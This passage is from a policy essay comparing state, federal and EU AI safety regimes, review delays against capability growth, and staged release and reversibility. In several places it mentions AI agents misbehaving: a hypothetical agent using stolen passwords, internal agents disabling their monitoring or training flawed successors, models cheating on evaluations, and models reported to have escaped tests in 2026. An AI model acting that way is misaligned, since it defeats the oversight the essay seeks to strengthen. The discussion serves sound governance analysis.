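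A larger fine would help, but California's main problem is that it lacks a shared goal. The state can punish Alder for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, so Alder's lawyers have good reason to advise weak ones. The law doesn't let any official decide that Alder's limit on acceptable risk is too high. The review clause doesn't solve this, because the changes that the state's technology department recommends each year are mainly to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. From 2027 the emergency office must also publish an anonymous summary of incidents, which could show that a problem is common but not which companies handle it badly.

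### New York adds an office but keeps the fines small

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the act close to California's law.

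The law still goes further than California's in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish a report each year.

| | First report of an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
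| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The new office is the most promising part of the law for experimentalists. Its staff could compare the frameworks of Alder, Birch and Cedar and ask Alder why it tests its agents half as often as the others do. A financial regulator also has experience of examining companies that know more than it does, though such examinations can go badly, as they did with banks' internal models.

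Hochul presented the law as a way for two leading technology states to share one standard while the federal government lagged behind. A shared standard helps developers, who can write one framework for both states. Critics of the amendments can answer that New York gave up its main source of pressure on developers in exchange. Without the ban on unreasonable risk, the office has no strong default to apply when a developer's explanation is poor. It can publish an embarrassing report, but a developer that would lose $100 million by delaying a model could easily accept the embarrassment and a $3 million fine. A power to restrict the model would matter more than a faster reporting deadline.

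### The White House accord has auditors before standards

President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and to hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

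The accord has some advantages. It includes Meta, which refused to sign the European Code, and the companies agreed to act within months, while Congress might have debated for years. Minimum standards could also serve as a provisional goal if the task force revised them in response to the first auditors' findings.

The order of the deadlines is awkward, however, because an auditor hired on the last day of December may spend a month deciding what to examine before there is a minimum standard to apply. Alder could use that month to agree with the auditor on a narrow inquiry, and a later standard might only describe what the auditors were already doing. The corporate monitors Cristie Ford studied had similar problems and did not share what they learned. The accord could avoid these problems if all six auditors answered the same questions and met to compare their findings.

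They would still have no way to make a company act. The accord is voluntary, and a president who is displeased with a developer can criticise it, withhold contracts or do nothing. This uncertainty is a poor penalty default, though it may frighten companies, because a developer can't tell which conduct will be penalised or how to avoid the penalty. The lack of a defined penalty is the accord's most serious weakness. Even a modest rule would help, such as making a company ineligible for new federal AI contracts if its auditor certified that the company had refused access to logs.

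### Bills that would give Washington the power to say no

Several members of Congress want binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would keep much of their discretion, but the regulator could block a model. That power could work as a penalty default if the regulator also told companies what kind of explanation would satisfy it. Otherwise, the regulator might use the power only in an emergency and have little influence the rest of the time.

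Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company could not earn anything from the model until it had convinced an official, so it would no longer benefit from withholding information. But like other approval systems, the Act would rely largely on the company's own evidence and do little about models used only internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three regimes, this is the closest to continuous supervision of banks. The evaluators could check internal evidence that regulators under the other regimes mostly take on trust. Opponents will probably object that the government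 could slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a fourth bill, proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily fine grows while a company delays, so it is better than California's penalty at getting a known fault corrected. It is less useful against concealment. Even if Alder were certain to be caught, a violation would have to last 400 days before the fines matched the $100 million it would save by hiding its weakness.

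All these proposals lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so the sponsors may find more support. The sponsors have concentrated on giving the government evaluators, vetoes and penalties. As Transformer describes them, the three main bills do not require developers to explain their methods to one another. A new federal regulator would need those explanations most in its first years, because few of its staff would know when to use its veto.

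## Can review keep up with AI, and can its mistakes be reversed?

An experimentalist regulator lets companies try different safety methods and corrects them when something goes wrong. This can fail if the correction arrives after the companies have moved on to a much more capable model, or if the damage can't be repaired. These are separate problems, though people often conflate them. A regulator can be slow and still safely supervise a product whose faults are easy to fix. But once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, even a very fast regulator can't recall it.

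### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent at Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, begins using stolen passwords. Alder notices after 60 days and reports it 15 days later. The agency needs 30 days to work out the cause and another 90 to agree on a new rule with the developers, who then take 45 days to change their systems. The whole process takes 240 days, or about eight months. If lawmakers cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to three, they would shorten it by 5%.

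Real delays vary just as much from stage to stage:

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Eleven months |
| Reporting | Most incidents under California's law | Up to 15 days after discovery |
| Analysis | METR's measurement of one model's abilities | At least one to two weeks |
| Agreement | Drafting of the EU's Code of Practice | More than nine months |
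| Changed practice | Wait before the AI Office could enforce the rules behind the Code | Almost 13 months |

The analysis could be faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but the work takes longer in practice because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people check whether the model cheated.

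Legislation is slower than any of these stages. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it won approval only in March 2024 (Reuel and Undheim, 2024, *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*). General-purpose models took off in between, and the negotiators had to add rules for them. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models if the models had taken off just after it passed.

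### How far models can move between reviews

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is likely to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the horizon doubles every four months. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

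If the horizon doubles every d months and the regulator revises its rules every T months, then

growth between revisions = 2^(T/d)

| Time between revisions | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
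| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Rules lag further behind than the table shows, because the evidence for them is already old when they take effect. Suppose an agency revises its rules every year and needs six months to turn evidence into changed practice. Just before the next revision takes effect, companies are following a rule based on evidence 18 months old. If the horizon doubles every four months, it has grown about 23-fold since then. With quarterly revisions and a one-month lag, it would have only doubled.

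These multiples don't measure danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier work. An eightfold longer horizon might make a model no more dangerous, or it might make a previously useless model useful to a terrorist. The measure also leaves out how many agents a company runs and what it lets them access.

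Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time is four months, a change of that size would mean the horizon grows by a factor of between about 6.6 and 10 in a year. But a systematic error in the human times could make any model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

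There is also a dispute about whether the trend applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

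In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They forecast that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, an agency that holds yearly reviews might finish only one before then. It would have longer if Naam's figures are right. Both arguments depend on information that companies chose to release, so an agency would do better to collect its own figures on companies' internal use of AI than to set its timetable by public benchmarks.

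### Ways to shorten the delay

A regulator could start a review in response to an event instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Reuel and Undheim suggest that the AI Act could have listed criteria for reopening its definition of systemic risk. Under the EU's Code, developers are already supposed to review their own frameworks after some incidents and near misses.

Suppose an agency starts a review whenever the best model's horizon doubles, and needs L months to change what companies do. The total growth is then

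2^(1 + L/d)

If the lag L is two months and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold before a triggered review changes practice. With six-monthly reviews and the same lag, it could grow fourfold. If the doubling time fell to two months, the horizon could grow fourfold with triggered reviews and 16-fold with six-monthly ones. Triggered reviews therefore limit this growth much better when progress accelerates, though the agency would have to hold more of them, and each would still take two months.

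The agency would also have to set the trigger well below the level it is worried about. Suppose it wants a new safeguard in place before any model reaches a 40-hour horizon. With a two-month lag and a four-month doubling time, it must start when the horizon reaches 28 hours. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, it should start when the measurement reaches about 12 hours. Good measurements may not exist when the agency needs them. In May 2026, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

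Anthropic uses a twofold threshold for accelerated research as a capability trigger. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it when Anthropic was still saying it might do so soon. A company that interprets its own trigger will probably be late to announce that it has been met, so an outside body should decide when it has.

Staged release gives the regulator evidence before most people are exposed to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release, called Project Glasswing, to learn about its risks first. Financial regulators have used limited trials since Britain introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 have followed. American and German agencies run similar programmes for self-driving cars. These programmes are good evidence that regulators can organise such trials, but weaker evidence that the trials catch serious dangers. If a fault harms one user in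 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance.

A standing power to impose temporary limits would let the agency act before finishing its analysis. In the password example, it could restrict Alder's agents on day 75, when the report arrived, and negotiate a permanent rule afterwards. That would cut the public's exposure time by more than two-thirds. The limit could expire after 60 days unless the agency gave reasons for keeping it, which might make officials less reluctant to impose one. The best evidence, from nuclear power, is mixed. American regulators gave Peach Bottom's owner 36 hours to shut its reactor down, but at Davis-Besse they drafted an order and then bargained.

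AI could help the regulator too, at least with searching. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and people then check them. Work that requires judgement is harder to delegate to AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

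Because of this pattern, AI tools may speed up companies more than the people reviewing them. Companies can use AI to write code, which a computer can often check, while much of an agency's work is deciding whether an explanation is convincing. AI tools could still make detection much faster if the agency had access to the logs, but they would do little to shorten the 90 days that Alder's rivals spent arguing over a new rule.

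### Approve, test or withdraw

However quickly the agency works, it has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate and learn from. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this decision formally. A developer has a new AI system that may harm people who don't use it. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and the developer is more optimistic than society, but the regulator can't observe by how much. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the system to everyone or to a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to produce useful information. In the second, the regulator can approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

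Let b be the benefit to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let h be the harm that society expects each additional user to cause to everybody else. The best policy has two steps:

1. If b is at least as large as h, allow full release. Otherwise, allow only a test and limit the number of users.
2. After the test, estimate b and h again. Approve full release if b is at least as large as h, and order withdrawal if it isn't.

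Suppose Alder's system is worth $100 a year to each user. The regulator sees a 20% chance that it will cost other people $1,000 per user, and otherwise it will cost them nothing. The expected harm of $200 per user exceeds the $100 benefit, so the regulator should not allow full release yet. A one-year test with 10,000 people has an expected net cost of $1 million. If it shows that the system is harmless, Alder can sell it to 100 million people, who together gain $10 billion a year. The test is well worth running even if it has only a modest chance of settling the question.

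A tax on the harm would work less well than a limit on the number of users. If Alder believes that the chance of harm is 2%, it expects a bill of $20 per user and releases the system anyway. The regulator could in principle design a tax that corrected for Alder's optimism, but Alder would then pretend to be more worried than it was in order to pay less. A limit works whatever Alder believes, and even if Alder is too poor to pay for the damage.

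Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish their problem from the usual one in economics, where a regulator tries to get a firm to reveal what it knows. In their problem, both sides are ignorant and both learn from the test. This is close to the experimentalists' argument, and it also requires that everyone can see the test result. If Alder could run four tests and report one, the second step would rest on bad evidence.

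Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage, and that withdrawal prevents all harm in the second period. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. In that case, the regulator allows any system whose expected benefit at least equals its expected harm and forbids the rest.

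That rule is probably too permissive where a safer test is possible. Suppose the chance of the $1,000 harm is only 5%. The expected harm is $50 and the benefit is $100, so the rule allows an irreversible release with an expected net gain of $50 per user. If Alder could first find out in a secure laboratory whether the system was harmful, it would release the system 95% of the time and gain $100 each time, for an average of $95 per user. The regulator should require the laboratory test unless the test or the delay costs more than the $45 difference.

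### What a company can take back

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests. It fits the assumptions best because Alder can switch it off for everybody within hours. But if the model has already given someone instructions for making a weapon, Alder can't take them back. Withdrawing the model also becomes more disruptive as hospitals and businesses come to depend on it, so the regulator should hold its second review before they do.

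If Alder lets people download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it loses control of every copy. A small test no longer limits the harm, because any one of the first 100 people to download the model can pass it to a million others. Alder should therefore run the test while it hosts the model, and include a version without safeguards, since people with the weights can often remove the safeguards. Approval to sell access to a model shouldn't automatically include approval to publish its weights.

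Mistakes can be hard to reverse even when a model is used only inside the company, where no outsider has a copy and Alder can stop the model at once. The number of users is a very poor guide to the danger, because a single internal agent could weaken the company's monitoring, help an attacker steal the weights or train a successor with the same hidden fault. If Alder's agents make 2,000 changes to its code each day and nobody notices a problem for 60 days, engineers may have to recheck 120,000 changes. Restoring an old copy of the code would be quicker, provided Alder knows when the trouble began and the agents could not alter that copy. The first stage of a test should therefore restrict what internal agents may do, and the regulator should review the results before Alder expands their permissions.

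| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company stop it? | Yes | No, once others have copies | Usually, unless the model escapes or someone steals it |
| What may remain afterwards | Harm already done and dangerous information | The model itself | Altered code, weaker safeguards or a flawed successor |
| Sensible first stage | A limited number of customers | Hosting only | Limited permissions and protected logs |

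### Where a limit has to come first

Trial and correction is defensible when each failure is small, somebody will notice it, and the company can stop the cause and compensate the victims. Many ordinary faults of hosted models meet these conditions, including wrong answers, excessive refusals and some kinds of fraud. Most experiments with monitor design do too, as long as the old monitor keeps running. Suppose Alder's faulty chatbot costs ten customers a day $500 each. After 240 days the damage is $1.2 million, which Alder can repay. Because the damage is proportional to the delay, cutting the delay to 75 days reduces it to $375,000.

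Experimentalist governance helps much less when the first serious failure could be catastrophic. Limits should be set in advance for models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for publishing the weights of such models, and for internal agents that could disable their own monitoring or train successors without human review. Only some cyberattacks call for limits in advance. A company can often restore a website from a backup, but an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people before anyone responds.

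An experimentalist would accept these limits but treat them as provisional too. Companies could still experiment within them, for example by testing in a sealed laboratory whether agents try to disable a copy of the monitor. Near misses would show whether to tighten or loosen the limit, without anyone having to learn from a catastrophe. Experimentalists can also point out that delay does irreversible harm, such as deaths from a disease that AI might have helped to cure. An economic model by Joshua Gans, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite, supports faster adoption when society learns about harms through use and can still reverse course.

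A precautionary regulator would begin from the founders' warning that their method is unlikely to thrive where errors are serious and irreversible. It would require developers to show that they can contain a possible harm before they start, and it would treat an unfamiliar danger as irreversible until someone showed otherwise. It could cite another model that Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find reasons to delay adoption while society learns about the risk of disaster. Testing in sealed laboratories doesn't fully address this concern, because in 2026 several companies' models got out of tests and into real systems.

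The precautionary reading is stronger for catastrophic risks, and the experimentalist one for nearly everything else. The hard cases are dangers that nobody has classified yet. Alder will want to call them reversible, and officials may not know enough to disagree. The agency could require Alder to show that it can reverse a mistake before it expands the use of a model. On a day chosen by an outside evaluator, Alder would have to shut the model down within an hour, cancel its access to other systems and restore its code from a protected copy. If Alder failed, the agency would treat the next stage as irreversible and keep the limit in place.
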